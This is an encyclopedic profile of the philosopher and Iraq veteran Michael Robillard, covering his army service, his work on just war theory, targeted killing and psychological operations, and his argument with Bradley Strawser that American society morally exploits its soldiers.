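# Michael Robillard: Career and Work in Military Ethics

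## How did an Army officer become a philosopher of war?

Michael Robillard is an American philosopher and Iraq War veteran who writes on the ethics of war. Since June 2025 he has taught ethics at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in Annapolis, Maryland. He is known mainly for two claims. With Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and Air Force veteran, he argues in *Outsourcing Duty* (2022) that American society morally exploits its soldiers by making them carry an unfair share of the moral responsibility for wars that the whole country wages. He also argues that there are no such things as killer robots. On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he lists his main research subjects as civil-military relations, counter-terrorism, veterans' issues, just war theory, new technologies and the warrior ethos, and says his non-academic writing deals mostly with freedom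 of speech and the importance of language.

### West Point and the 82nd Airborne

Robillard comes from Whitman, Massachusetts. He majored in art, philosophy and literature at the US Military Academy at West Point, with a focus in philosophy, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's biography, *Dr. Michael Robillard*. He was in his final year when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place. In a Macmillan book, a professor who arrived at West Point in 1997 recalls that final-year cadets before the attacks could expect postings at home and a tour in Germany or Korea, but "couldn't really count on combat". Robillard was commissioned as a second lieutenant in June 2002, nine months before the United States invaded Iraq.

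After the infantry officers' course, parachute training and Ranger School, Robillard went to Iraq with the 82nd Airborne Division and led a light infantry platoon, his first command. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates the deployment from June 2003 to January 2004, while the Naval Academy dates it from spring 2003 to early 2004. In 2022 he told a hometown audience that Staff Sergeant Keith Callahan, who served under him in Iraq, was "the best platoon sergeant I ever had" (Seelye, *Soldiers' stories of crisis*, 2022). Callahan died in action on a later deployment to Iraq.

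Robillard spent most of his remaining service on staff and administrative work. From July 2004 to July 2006 he was a plans and operations officer in the division's personnel section, and he spent about a month of that time on relief work after Hurricane Katrina in autumn 2005. He then commanded a replacement company until December 2006, served as second-in-command of a rear detachment until April 2007, and left active duty that June. The Naval Academy's biography also mentions Iraq, Katrina and his departure from active duty, but the details of his staff and command posts, including the dates, come from his own CV.

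His awards include the Combat Infantryman's Badge and the Ranger Tab, a qualification soldiers earn by completing Ranger School. The Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study's profile, *Michael Robillard*, describes him as a "former Army Ranger", which many readers will take to mean that he served in the 75th Ranger Regiment, but all the Army posts on his CV are with the 82nd Airborne.

### The junior officer's dilemma

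Just war theory is the body of argument about when people may fight a war and how they may fight it. Its two parts are *jus ad bellum*, which covers the justice of going to war, and *jus in bello*, which covers conduct during the war. An army can therefore follow every rule of conduct in a war that its government had no right to begin. The usual tests for going to war include a just cause, a right intention and a legitimate authority. *Fighting a Just War Justly* (2005), by an Army ethicist, rejects the test of right intention, arguing that a police officer who stops an attacker in the hope of a promotion has still saved the victim.

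The earliest talk on Robillard's CV is *The Moral Dilemma of an Unjust War*, which he wrote with Captain Abraham Osborn for a Joint Service Conference on Professional Ethics in Virginia in January 2006, while he was still on the division's staff. The two captains described the grounds for the Iraq War as ethically ambiguous at best and asked what a junior officer who thinks so ought to do.

Civilian friends kept asking Osborn and Robillard why they didn't just leave the military, but they thought this too simple. A soldier who leaves before the end of a contracted term risks prison and a less than honorable discharge, and objecting to one particular war gives little protection. In a British case from the same year, described in a paper on integrity and selective objection, the Royal Air Force court-martialled Flight Lieutenant Malcolm Kendall-Smith for refusing to go to Iraq. Osborn and Robillard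 had also sworn to defend the Constitution and obey lawful orders, and they took that oath seriously.

Their obligations to the platoon troubled them more. In their experience, most young recruits had joined for a better life or for college money, and most of their own soldiers would be the first in their families to go to college. A lieutenant who has come to think of these people as family is loyal both to them and to his own moral code, and "My troops need me" begins to look like a reason for taking part in a war he believes to be wrong. Montrose (2013), in *Unjust War and a Soldier's Moral Dilemma*, later described the soldier's conflict as one between obligations to self and to state. A junior officer also has a duty not to abandon the thirty or forty people under him and a duty not to lead them in an unjust cause.

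Osborn and Robillard proposed that an officer's response to an unjust war should depend on how unjust it is. The officer first asks whether the war fails all the tests for going to war or only one, and whether it fails them plainly or arguably. He then asks how much he knows about the politics of the war and how much he ought to know, since older moral theology excuses "invincible ignorance", which a person could not have overcome. Finally, he looks at results. They held that once a country has begun a war unjustly, the officer's reasoning becomes utilitarian. If the war removes a cruel dictator and spreads democracy and human rights, there is an adequate case for staying. If it produces no such goods, while leaders commit further violations and success looks unlikely, there is a strong case for leaving. An officer who leaves still owes the soldiers something, and must work from outside the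 military to resolve the conflict.

They declined to say how to weigh these considerations against one another, because they thought a formula would repeat the oversimplification they were criticizing. That is reasonable for a conference paper, but more detail would not fix the argument's main problem. A lieutenant who knows too little to judge whether a war is just is hardly better placed to predict whether it will do more good than harm. And if good results can justify continued service in a war that began unjustly, the rules about starting wars constrain the people who have to fight them much less.

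Their position was still more demanding than one that cadets could encounter in class. An instructor's outline, *Conceptual overview of required philosophy course I taught at West Point* (2005), includes a sample argument that officers must serve even in wars they believe unjust, because they did not make the decision, they lack the information to judge it, and following procedure is their most realistic way to achieve justice. The instructor was teaching students to separate premises from conclusions, so this may not have been West Point's official view. Osborn and Robillard accepted the point about officers' lack of information but rejected the conclusion that officers must always serve. They said that the officers who carried out Adolf Hitler's and Saddam Hussein's orders should not have continued to serve.

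### Ian Fishback

Fishback graduated from West Point in 2001, a year ahead of Robillard, and *A Complicated Legacy* (2023) also places him in Iraq with the 82nd Airborne in 2003. There he saw American troops break prisoners' bones and strip them naked in freezing cold, according to Michigan Public's *The final, anguished years of a warrior-scholar who exposed torture* (2021). He protested within his chain of command for more than a year before going to Human Rights Watch, and in 2005 he wrote to Senator John McCain. His meetings with McCain and other members of Congress helped pass the Detainee Treatment Act that year.

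Fishback complained on behalf of the soldiers as well as the prisoners. He said the Army had stopped following the Geneva Conventions without replacing them with a clear standard, so soldiers were improvising. When photographs from Abu Ghraib prison came out, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that the trouble lay with a few bad apples. Fishback thought officials were making scapegoats of the soldiers. Marc Garlasco, his contact at Human Rights Watch, told Michigan Public that Fishback also worried about the moral injury soldiers had suffered by taking part in torture.

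Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something one believes to be wrong. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), though a person can have both. In *An Alternate View of Moral Injury*, Bonenberger (2024) describes PTSD as a diagnosable and physiologically distinct injury and reports that 7% of veterans develop it, by the Department of Veterans Affairs' count.

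Strawser applies the idea more widely than Fishback's case requires. In an interview that he and Robillard gave for PBS's *A Moral Irresponsibility of America* (2022), he said that soldiers can also suffer moral injury in a war whose justice is unclear, because they do not know where they stand. A Simons Center collection of military ethics papers (2026) includes a similar argument that uncertainty about a war's justice multiplies moral injury. This seems plausible but is harder to establish. Unlike someone who helped to torture a prisoner, a soldier who fought within the rules in a doubtful war may have no particular act to regret, only uncertainty about whether the war was just.

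Fishback stayed in the Army until 2014, serving in the Special Forces and teaching at West Point, and received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Michigan in 2021. By then he was seriously ill, and friends thought he was becoming increasingly paranoid. He died on 19 November 2021, aged 42, in an adult foster care facility. Robillard had met him at a military ethics conference in Spain in 2018 and had interviewed him on a podcast. Hubhopper lists Robillard and Bob Underwood, an Army lieutenant colonel, as its hosts. Robillard and Fishback last spoke by telephone on Veterans Day, about a week before Fishback died.

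Robillard said of Ian Fishback in Whitman, "Our country gravely failed him," and added that the case was "not unique at all". Xenakis and Sherman, in *The Ian Fishback we knew and the nation failed*, agree that the country failed him and blame the Army and the Department of Veterans Affairs, though they also write that Fishback, like many veterans, denied his own suffering. His case may be less typical than Robillard suggests, since few veterans have accused their own army of torture before Congress, and Hi-Phi Nation's *An Upsetting Update on Veteran's day 2021* lists harassment over his whistle-blowing among the things that wore him down.

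On 31 January 2017, *Hi-Phi Nation*, a philosophy podcast by Barry Lam, then of Vassar College, combined Fishback's story with Robillard's theory about the moral burdens that fall on soldiers who carry out a president's orders, in *Moral Exploitation* (2017). In a bonus recording, Robillard talked about civil liberties in counterinsurgency wars. Robillard had chosen his subject before the program brought in Fishback. He had been giving talks on the exploitation of soldiers since October 2013, and Lam explained in Hi-Phi Nation's *Blogging at Leiter Reports this week* (2017) that he had already recorded Robillard on moral exploitation when he first met Fishback, whom he had sought out because the program needed a story.

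The following week's episode of Hi-Phi Nation, *The Morality of War* (2017), covered a dispute that bears on the paper with Osborn. On the traditional view, political leaders are responsible for the war itself, and soldiers who follow the rules of conduct do no wrong by fighting, even if their side is in the wrong. If this view is correct, the junior officer of 2006 has much less reason to agonize. Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan, a guest on the episode, argue instead that fighting for an unjust cause is itself usually wrong.

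### Soldiers and everyone else

Robillard traces *Outsourcing Duty* to an unease between veterans and citizens that he and Strawser noticed throughout their military careers and again when they taught soldiers. The all-volunteer force and the civil-military divide explain this unease. Since conscription ended in 1973, the US military has consisted only of people who chose to enlist. About 1% of Americans serve, and the divide is the gap in experience and understanding between them and the society they serve.

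Robillard says the divide has grown with each generation. Men from the same town went to the First World War in one unit and came home together, and they had the rest of their lives to work out with each other what they had done. In Vietnam, soldiers rotated in and out individually, which weakened this bond, and the end of the draft weakened it further. He told PBS that by the last years of the War on Terror, special forces and drone pilots were doing most of the fighting, so even the 1% figure overstates how many people carried the burden.

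This is a sketch, and the two men's evidence for the divide is mostly anecdotal. Each year Strawser asks hundreds of his students at the Naval Postgraduate School whether strangers have thanked them for their service, and whether the thanks made them uncomfortable. Every hand goes up both times, but a show of hands in front of a professor who has written on the subject is weak evidence about veterans in general. In Whitman, Robillard asked whether anyone knew the story of Jared Monti, a Medal of Honor recipient from neighboring Abington who died in Afghanistan in 2006. He doubted that many people in the area did, and said he hadn't known it himself. That is a telling example of public inattention, but because Robillard is a veteran, it doesn't neatly separate those who served from those who didn't.

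Some volunteers also describe their position differently. In Brookings' *The Citizen-Soldier*, the former Marine Phil Klay writes that joining up exposes a person to moral as well as physical risk. He quotes his friend Elliot Ackerman, a veteran of five tours, as saying, "I chose it and I kept choosing it." Ackerman speaks of this with sadness but treats the burden as his own.

### The doctorate

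Robillard studied philosophy at the University of Victoria in British Columbia from 2009 to 2011, earning a master's degree and assisting on a course about violence, war and terrorism. He taught part-time at two Massachusetts colleges, including a course on the ethics of war and peace at Bridgewater State University, and then entered the doctoral program at the University of Connecticut, where he earned a second master's degree in 2014. He then visited Melbourne, Canberra and Oxford, spent his last doctoral year as a research fellow at the Naval Academy, and received his PhD in 2016. UConn's *Recent Graduate Dr. Michael Robillard Featured on Hi-Phi Nation* confirms the doctorate, while the second master's degree, the visits and the part-time teaching come from his CV.

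According to his CV, Robillard's dissertation was titled *The Moral Dimensions of Vulnerability and Exploitation*, and his two main advisers were Hallie Liberto and Michael Lynch. Liberto was working on a closely related problem, the place of vulnerability in exploitation, which she examined in *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014).

Philosophers generally start from the idea that A exploits B when A takes unfair advantage of B, the wording used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An account of exploitation has to explain what makes B vulnerable and what A gains. In a sweatshop, the worker is vulnerable because she is poor, and the owner gains cheap labor. Robillard argued that philosophers had understood both vulnerability and gain too narrowly. He held that people's moral commitments alone can make them as vulnerable as a physical, economic, epistemic or emotional constraint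 would. He also argued that A can gain by making B bear a moral burden, rather than by extracting a good or service. He applied the theory to military recruitment and commercial surrogacy.

The lieutenant in Robillard's paper with Osborn fits the first of these revisions well. He stays because he will not desert his platoon, and an army can rely on that without threatening him or paying him more.

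The difficulty is deciding what counts as "unfair". If a conscience is enough to make someone exploitable, then nurses, parents and anyone else who takes a duty seriously are exploitable too, yet most of the people who rely on them do nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the general worry to Richard Arneson, who observed that there will be as many conceptions of exploitation as theories of what people owe each other. To show that soldiers are exploited, and don't simply have a hard and honorable job, Robillard needs to explain how much moral responsibility would have been their fair share.

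## Where has he worked since his doctorate, and with whom?

Much of Robillard's best-known work dates from his 2015–2016 fellowship year at the Stockdale Center. According to his CV, he spoke at the Naval Academy in March 2016 on military recruitment and the moral exploitation of soldiers, published a paper on moral exploitation with Strawser in April, and presented "No Such Thing as Killer Robots" in Florence in May.

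He next worked at the University of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. His CV dates the post from 2016 to 2020, but the U.S. Naval Academy says he started in 2017. The earliest Oxford teaching he lists was in spring 2017, which fits either date. He also held a junior research fellowship at Linacre College and continued to teach the American military throughout. From November 2017, he taught a three-hour introduction to ethics two to four times a year for Naval Special Warfare in California and Virginia. In spring 2019, he taught ethical theory to officers at the Naval Postgraduate School.

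### The Oxford project

Robillard's Oxford job was part of Global Terrorism and Collective Moral Responsibility, a project funded by the European Research Council and led by Seumas Miller, a philosopher with posts at Charles Sturt University in Australia, Delft and Oxford. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Global Terrorism & Collective Moral Responsibility* lists Delft University of Technology as the host and dates the project from September 2015 to September 2021. Charles Sturt University's *How to fight terrorism and not turn evil* puts the grant at €2.5 million.

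Miller proposed to treat counter-terrorism as a moral responsibility shared by governments, security institutions and citizens, and to work out which tactics a liberal democracy may use. The tactics it examined included targeted killing, drone warfare, preventive detention and the bulk collection of metadata, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The researchers consulted practitioners as well as philosophers. They held thirteen workshops and interviewed twenty-five people, including former heads of intelligence agencies and senior commanders who had served in Iraq, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*.

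On Miller's theory, only individual human beings bear collective responsibility, and they bear it jointly when they act together toward a common end. The bomb-maker, the driver and the lookout are jointly responsible for the explosion, and there is no need to blame "the cell" as a separate entity. This was close to Robillard's own subject. His dissertation was about people who carry too much of a moral burden, and if responsibility belongs to individuals, we can at least ask whether one of them is carrying too much.

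### Strawser, Jenkins and Burri

Strawser, his closest collaborator, also took his doctorate at Connecticut, then taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. He and Robillard edited *Who Should Die?* (2017) with Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University. Robillard disagrees with both men about autonomous weapons. He wrote an essay on the subject, also in 2017, with Susanne Burri, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics.

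*Who Should Die?* is a collection about liability to attack in war. A person is liable if his conduct means that an attacker does not wrong him by killing him. A sniper firing at a patrol is clearly liable. It is harder to say whether an army cook is, or a soldier who fights within the rules for an unjust cause. Traditionalists and revisionists disagree about the soldier. Robillard's own chapter is called "Fighting for One's Self".

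### Targeted killing

Terrorists make the problem of liability harder because they don't wear uniforms. Robillard addresses this in *Targeted Killing and Black Boxes*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog written with Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, which later joined Miller's project. They begin with the soldier in uniform, whom an enemy may shoot without looking into what he has done. They think this convention rests on two assumptions, that a person in uniform poses a threat and that he put the uniform on voluntarily, knowing this. He also knows he can stop being a target by dropping his weapon and raising his hands.

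When fighters don't wear uniforms, somebody has to interpret each person's behavior, and Regan and Robillard compare three standards for doing so. The United States holds that it may target anyone whose conduct shows him to be "part of" a group it is fighting, whatever his function in the group. The International Committee of the Red Cross would include only those who serve in combat functions. Israel's Supreme Court treats all such people as civilians, whom the state may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Regan and Robillard think the Israeli standard gives the clearest notice of what will get a person killed, but they aren't satisfied with it, because some terrorist groups resemble armies and pose a threat that outlasts any one attack.

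Regan and Robillard don't choose a standard, but they object that governments keep their criteria secret for fear that terrorists will adapt. If people are liable only when they passed up a reasonable chance to stop being a threat, they need some idea of which behavior counts as threatening. The argument is weakest for committed fighters, since a man who plants bombs for al-Qaeda hardly needs a published list to know that he has made himself a target. It is much stronger for drivers and people who lend out a room, and strongest for civilians whose daily routine happens to match a suspicious pattern. Regan and Robillard worry most about these civilians.

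### Psychological operations

Robillard wrote two chapters for Miller, Henschke and Feltes's *Counter-Terrorism* (2021), a volume from the project. In "Kill, wound or capture" he sets out moral considerations that official guidance on targeted killing rarely makes explicit, and he lets commanders decide how strictly to apply them. The other chapter is about psychological operations, in which a military uses leaflets, broadcasts or social media to change what foreign audiences think and do. A third chapter from 2021, in Henschke, Reed and colleagues' *Counter-Terrorism, Ethics and Technology*, is about the moral significance of narrative, imagery and social signaling in targeted killing.

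Just war theory gives little guidance on psychological operations because its tests apply to physical events, such as an army crossing a border or one soldier shooting another. Robillard denies that this leaves states free to do anything to each other short of violence, including hacking elections and spreading disinformation, or that they ought to prefer these methods because fewer people die. He borrows two ideas from Bob Underwood, the Army officer who co-hosted his podcast. One is that messages have physical effects, as when a false report of a coup sets off riots, and the other is that physical acts send messages. His main example is Abu Ghraib. He thinks the photographs from the prison probably did more for al-Qaeda's recruitment than any effort of al-Qaeda's own, though he gives no recruitment figures and only refers readers to an article on the strategic harm done by torture.

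From this he concludes that a drone strike on a guilty man may be justified in isolation and still be wrong once commanders consider how local civilians, al-Qaeda's foot soldiers, the host government and the American public will take it. Commanders therefore need a good justification that these audiences at least partly recognize. He suggests that strikes should come with a simple explanation of the form "if you do X, we will respond with force Y, for moral reason Z," where Z is a reason the audience respects. He would rather the military quote the Koran on honorable warriors, or show that the dead man had broken al-Qaeda's own code, than cite subclauses of humanitarian law.

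Regan and Robillard had found that targeted killing lacks the warning "If you do X." But governments keep X secret for the reason the two of them gave, and the chapter offers no way around this. The demand for recognition is also a problem, because a population that rejects every American justification could make every American strike wrong, however guilty the target. Robillard calls his claims rules of thumb that circumstances can override, so he would presumably allow some of those strikes. Public reaction would then be one consideration against a strike for a commander to weigh, which is sensible but much less than Robillard seemed to be asking for.

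He also argues that psychological operations can be worse than violence. He says a population that lives in permanent fear of drones may be worse off than one that briefly suffers damage from tanks and troops and then regards the fighting as over. This example doesn't isolate the effect of messages very well, because the fear depends on real drones. He is more persuasive about an army that uses covert propaganda to destroy a society's trust in all its institutions. Yet he allows in an endnote that an army may need "black" propaganda, which it falsely attributes to someone else, against a stubborn enemy, and he doesn't say how much would be too much.

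### Leaving the universities

In 2020 Robillard moved to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study for a one-year fellowship. His project was about privacy, accountability and how to build trustworthy institutions in an age of big data. He then left academia. By August 2021, according to The Warrior Soul Podcast (2021), he had co-founded Christian Veterans United, an organization that promotes Christian discipleship, duty to country and "masculine virtue".

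Robillard had begun publicly criticizing universities while at Oxford. In his 2018 essay *In Defense of Offense*, written for the online magazine Quillette, he describes a run of attacks on speakers and professors at American colleges, including one at Middlebury College in which demonstrators injured a liberal professor who was hosting the libertarian author Charles Murray. He attributes the trend to three mistaken beliefs. The first is that words which distress a listener amount to a physical attack, so the listener may hit back. He traces this belief to Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, arguing that if all talk is a disguised struggle for power, then words are weapons and there is no obvious reason not to answer them with heavier weapons. The second is that members of historically privileged groups should keep quiet for the sake of marginalized ones. The third is that some claims are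 wrong to make, even if they may be true, because bad people will exploit them.

The chapter on psychological operations fits awkwardly with this essay. In it, Robillard argues that words can do more damage than tanks, and that people who spread a message are responsible for the harm it foreseeably causes. People who want to keep a speaker off campus reason in much the same way. He could reply that an army running a deception campaign means to manipulate its audience, whereas a lecturer stating an opinion does not. That difference is real, but the chapter relies on a comparison to shouting "fire" in a crowded theater, which he considers wrong because the stampede is predictable.

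He explained his reasons for leaving academia in an interview with Smith for the conservative site Campus Reform, *Dr. Michael Robillard says academia betrayed him*. He said he noticed a shift toward "woke-ism" when he started graduate school in 2009, and that more radical ideas took hold around 2015. He described Oxford as his dream job but said nobody there would criticize an ideology he considered plainly contradictory, for fear of "the shame mob". Law & Liberty's *Canceling College* adds that he found the same intolerance at Notre Dame and published an essay called "How I left Academia, or, How Academia Left Me" in June 2021.

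All of this is Robillard's own account. Neither Smith nor Law & Liberty quotes anyone else from Oxford or Notre Dame, and neither reports that either university disciplined him. His complaint about Oxford is that colleagues kept silent, but the Uehiro Centre's blog reposted *In Defense of Offense*, so he could publish his own dissent there.

He made the full case in *Don't Go to College* (August 2022), which he wrote with Timothy Gordon, a Catholic writer who had lost his job as head of a theology department after speaking out about riots in American cities. They argue that universities should teach students to understand the world, but that American universities now tell them to change it before they know anything about it. Their philosophy is openly religious. They want teaching to rest on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, particularly the principles that human beings have free will and that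 nature is intelligible and has a purpose. They say that a neo-Marxism which puts revolution above wisdom has replaced this tradition. They think most young people would do better to take an apprenticeship and read on their own, but they make an exception for careers that require a science or engineering degree, and they list some colleges they still recommend.

For students who enroll anyway, they propose a campaign of disruption in which students act as "double agents", provoke left-wing professors into saying indefensible things, record them and get at least two of them fired. Even friendly reviewers objected. George Leef, in the James G. Martin Center's *You Say You Want a Revolution*, agreed with most of the book but pointed out that it gives no example of these tactics working, and he expected administrators to protect their own side. Auguste Meyrat, in Religion & Liberty Online's *Does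 College Get in the Way of Education?*, called the suggestions "foolhardy at best and life-ruining at worst" and guessed that they came from Gordon. Robillard put his name to them whether or not he wrote them, and they are hard to reconcile with his 2018 essay, which listed among its outrages a crowd of students at Evergreen State College demanding a professor's resignation.

### Back to Annapolis

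Robillard had returned to college teaching by spring 2024, when he began an introductory philosophy course at Stonehill College in Massachusetts. The following academic year, he taught military science to Boston College's Army ROTC cadets, who are students training to become officers. In spring 2025, he also taught ethics at a nursing school in Brockton. That June he returned to the Stockdale Center, where the U.S. Naval Academy lists him as Special Instructor of Ethics.

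Robillard's CV, which he has updated since taking the job, lists no publications from 2025 or 2026. The latest is "Skin in the Game: Moral Exploitation and National Military Service", an article for the *Journal of Military Ethics* that he dates to 2024 and still describes as forthcoming. He gave a talk with a similar title at the Academy in March 2019, while he was at Oxford.

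## What does he mean by the moral exploitation of soldiers?

Robillard and Strawser define moral exploitation as "unfairly offloading or outsourcing moral burdens onto those who are vulnerable". Parry borrows this phrase in *From the classroom to the frontline* to criticize military recruiting in British schools. *The Moral Exploitation of Soldiers* (Robillard and Strawser, 2016) begins with the journalist Sebastian Junger, who annoyed a television host by saying that soldiers in Afghanistan seldom discussed the war they were fighting. Like Junger, Robillard and Strawser are struck by how young most soldiers are and how morally serious their work is. They argue that soldiers carry moral burdens for a society that has mostly stopped paying attention.

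### From exploitation to moral exploitation

In ordinary exploitation, one party gains unfairly from another's vulnerability. Suppose a car breaks down in the desert and the only tow-truck driver for a hundred miles demands $3,000. The motorist is right to pay, since she might otherwise die, and both end up better off. Most people would still say he exploited her. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation. According to the chapter abstracts on PhilPeople, Robillard and Strawser discuss it in the first chapter of *Outsourcing Duty*, along with structural exploitation, where the unfairness lies in a social arrangement rather than a single deal.

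In moral exploitation, the stronger party gains by making the weaker one carry a moral burden. Parry and Easton, in *‘Filling the Ranks’*, give an example from outside the military. A politician deliberately keeps the criteria for asylum vague, so that inexperienced junior officials have to decide who may stay. This makes the officials more likely to do something seriously wrong and lets the politician avoid some difficult choices.

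"Outsourcing" is a slightly misleading word, because one person doesn't lose responsibility when another acquires it. The politician is still to blame for bad asylum decisions, perhaps more than before. He has handed over the job of deciding, along with the risk of deciding wrongly and having to live with the result. The claim about soldiers is more plausible if we read it the same way. Voters remain answerable for their country's wars, but they don't have to do what the wars require.

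### A recruit at a checkpoint

A recruit might enlist at 18 for the college money and a year later be guarding a checkpoint in Iraq when a car fails to slow down. He may kill a family whose driver misunderstood the signs if he fires, but a bomb may kill his squad if he doesn't.

He was vulnerable when he enlisted because he was young and knew little about the war or what he would have to do in it. Robillard and Strawser consider parts of American military recruitment misleading, according to the publisher's summary that NDIAS (2022) reprints. Once he was in Iraq, his loyalty to the squad also made him vulnerable, in the sense Robillard developed in his dissertation.

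If it is wrong to fight in an unjust war, his burden includes judging whether he should be at the checkpoint at all, as well as deciding what to do about the car. The revisionist philosopher Jeff McMahan, in his endorsement of Robillard and Strawser's *Outsourcing Duty*, stresses that soldiers must take responsibility for life-and-death decisions in wars they have little information about.

Civilians gain by avoiding all this. They face little disruption and no physical danger. Seelye reported that Robillard told his audience in Whitman that civilians are also largely immune to moral injury and the dilemmas that cause it. A voter who supported the invasion, for example, never has to decide about the car. Robillard and Strawser add that the custom of thanking soldiers for their service discourages serious public debate about the wars. A civilian who has thanked the recruit may feel that he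 has done his part.

It is harder to show that the arrangement is unfair. Robillard and Strawser argue that citizens have a duty to their country, based partly on a social contract and partly on what the country has passed down to them. If so, people who leave all the fighting to others may not be giving what they owe. But societies often divide moral labor. Surgeons and judges also make grave decisions on behalf of everyone else, and few people think we exploit them. The natural reply is that they are older, train for years, usually had other good careers open to them and can resign. The argument therefore depends heavily on who enlists.

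### Who enlists?

*Outsourcing Duty* examines recruits' age, race, sex, class, region and family history. Oberdiek (2023), in *Review of "Outsourcing Duty"*, reads the work as saying that soldiers come mostly from "the lower strata of society". *Soldiers of Burden*, a review in the conservative magazine Chronicles, for which Robillard has also written, mentions rural and working-class people, Southern men and members of military families.

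The income figures don't support the phrase "lower strata". In his article "Skin in the Game", Robillard notes that 43% of recruits come from neighborhoods with incomes of about $41,000 to $66,000 a year. CNA's *Non-Prior Service (NPS) and Prior Service (PS) Active Component Enlisted Accessions, FY18*, a set of tables on new recruits, shows that this bracket covers the second and third fifths of the income scale, which contain 40% of American households. These neighborhoods' share of recruits is therefore only about three percentage points higher than their share of households.

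The poorest fifth supplied 19.3% of recruits in 2018, slightly less than its share, and CNA's *Non-Prior Service (NPS) and Prior Service (PS) Active Component Enlisted Accessions, FY19* puts the figure for the following year at 19.7%. The Army drew 22.5% of its recruits from this fifth in 2018, compared with 17% or 18% in the other services. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Demographics of the U.S. Military* describes the pattern as middle-class, with both the richest and the poorest neighborhoods underrepresented. VoxEU's *Skill-biased technological change and the demographic composition of the US military, 1979-2008* argues that the idea of a "poverty draft" was accurate in the past but no longer is.

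These figures are based on neighborhood income because the Defense Department doesn't routinely ask recruits what their parents earn, so a recruit from a poor family in an average neighborhood counts as average. The figures also don't measure whether a recruit had a realistic chance of going to college. They are consistent with the claim that many recruits had few good options, but not with the claim that the military recruits mainly from the poor.

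Age is better evidence for Robillard and Strawser's theory. About 70% of enlisted marines are 24 or younger, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Robillard told the Whitman audience that special forces units did much of the fighting. Special forces soldiers are usually older men who have re-enlisted knowing what the work involves. The theory requires the same person to be both vulnerable and burdened, but the most vulnerable soldiers are 18-year-olds and the burden is most concentrated on veteran commandos. This mismatch would grow in the future Robillard and Strawser imagine, in which civilians with joysticks control "bio-enhanced, body-cammed Super Spartans".

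### Moral risk

Parry and Easton reach a similar conclusion about recruitment without having to prove exploitation. They define moral risk as the risk of committing a serious wrong, and argue that people have a claim against others who expose them to it. They ask us to imagine waking up with no memory of the night before, knowing only that we were either the attacker or the victim in an assault. They think that, for some level of injury, we would rather find out that we had been the victim, even if the attacker had a complete excuse, such as strong but misleading evidence that the victim was about to kill several people. The recruit who, with good reason, fires on a family that turns out to be harmless is in much the same position, and has suffered a loss even though he isn't to blame.

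Making war safer for soldiers wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose an army had armor that made its soldiers invulnerable and a drug that prevented psychological trauma. Parry and Easton would still object if it recruited disadvantaged teenagers, because it would still expose them to the risk of wrongly killing people.

Parry and Easton list several ways to increase a person's moral risk: putting him where wrongdoing is more likely, paying or coercing him, misleading him, or weakening his ability to think critically. Another is to concentrate risky work on people who are badly placed to do it well, which is moral exploitation in Robillard and Strawser's sense if someone else benefits. Traditionalists don't fault soldiers merely for fighting in an unjust war. Parry and Easton reply that nearly every operation carries some risk of war crimes, and that nobody can be certain the traditional view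 is correct.

Their detailed case is about Britain, where 23% of recruits in 2021–2022 enlisted before they turned 18. In 2014 the education department promoted to schools a teaching resource on the armed forces that didn't mention death or killing. The American system is less open to criticism in some ways, because only about 6% of its recruits are minors and it gives veterans a supported route into higher education that British veterans lack.

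Parry and Easton also offer a way to avoid the problem of fair shares. Defenders of recruitment often say that a military career does young people more good than harm. Parry and Easton respond with the example of a woman who needs vitamin C but is allergic to apples. Someone gives her an orange and apple smoothie when he could have given her plain orange juice. Even if the smoothie does her more good than harm, he has wronged her, because he could have provided the benefit without the harm.

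On this approach, we ask whether the Army could have filled its ranks while telling recruits more, enlisting them later or training them better. If it could have, it exposed the recruit at the checkpoint to needless moral risk. This is easier to establish than exploitation, because we don't have to calculate what fraction of the country's moral burden he ought to carry. But we learn less about civilians, who are Robillard's main target, because a government can expose soldiers to needless moral risk through carelessness, without any voter gaining from it.

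### Choice and victimhood

The fact that American soldiers are volunteers doesn't rule out exploitation, though many people will think it does. Oberdiek puts "volunteer" in quotation marks because he thinks most recruits don't make an informed choice among several attractive alternatives. Even a recruit who gave informed consent could be exploited, like the motorist in the desert, who knows exactly what she is paying and why.

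Robillard and Strawser also consider soldiers who seem to take on more moral risk than duty requires, for the sake of the country. This describes Elliot Ackerman, the veteran of five tours who said he kept choosing the burden, better than it describes the 18-year-old. It is hard to see how the country exploited Ackerman on his fifth tour unless it did something wrong besides accepting his offer. Parry and Easton suggest that the state might wrong a recruit by failing to offer him a better choice. Enlisting may be the best choice he has because he can't change how the military recruits or fights, but the state can.

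A veteran whom the Chronicles reviewer consulted worried instead that talk of exploitation could turn soldiers into another group of victims and deny their free will. Robillard is aware of this danger. He told the Whitman audience about a "veterans' paradox", in which a veteran who speaks about military policy sounds either like a "pacifistic victim" or a "war-hawk shill", and he described the book as an attempt to walk a tightrope.

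A stronger reply follows from the theory itself. Only someone capable of moral choice can carry a moral burden, so anyone who thinks the recruit has too much responsibility must accept that he can make moral choices. But this also limits what Robillard and Strawser can say about his vulnerability, because the more they stress that he was too young and ill-informed to choose military service, the less responsible he seems for what he does at the checkpoint. Parry and Easton's point about excused wrongdoing helps here, since a soldier can be blameless for doing something terrible and still have to live with it.

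Some of the pressure on soldiers comes from how they see themselves. In "Risk, War, and the Dangers of Soldier Identity", which he dates to 2016, Robillard observes that soldiers may spend a career preparing for a day that never arrives. This is good, but it can feel strange to soldiers, who naturally want to be useful and fulfill their role. A soldier who has waited years to prove himself might be too ready to see a threat in an approaching car. He might also volunteer for a war without asking hard questions, even if no recruiter deceives him.

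### Pay, a draft or national service

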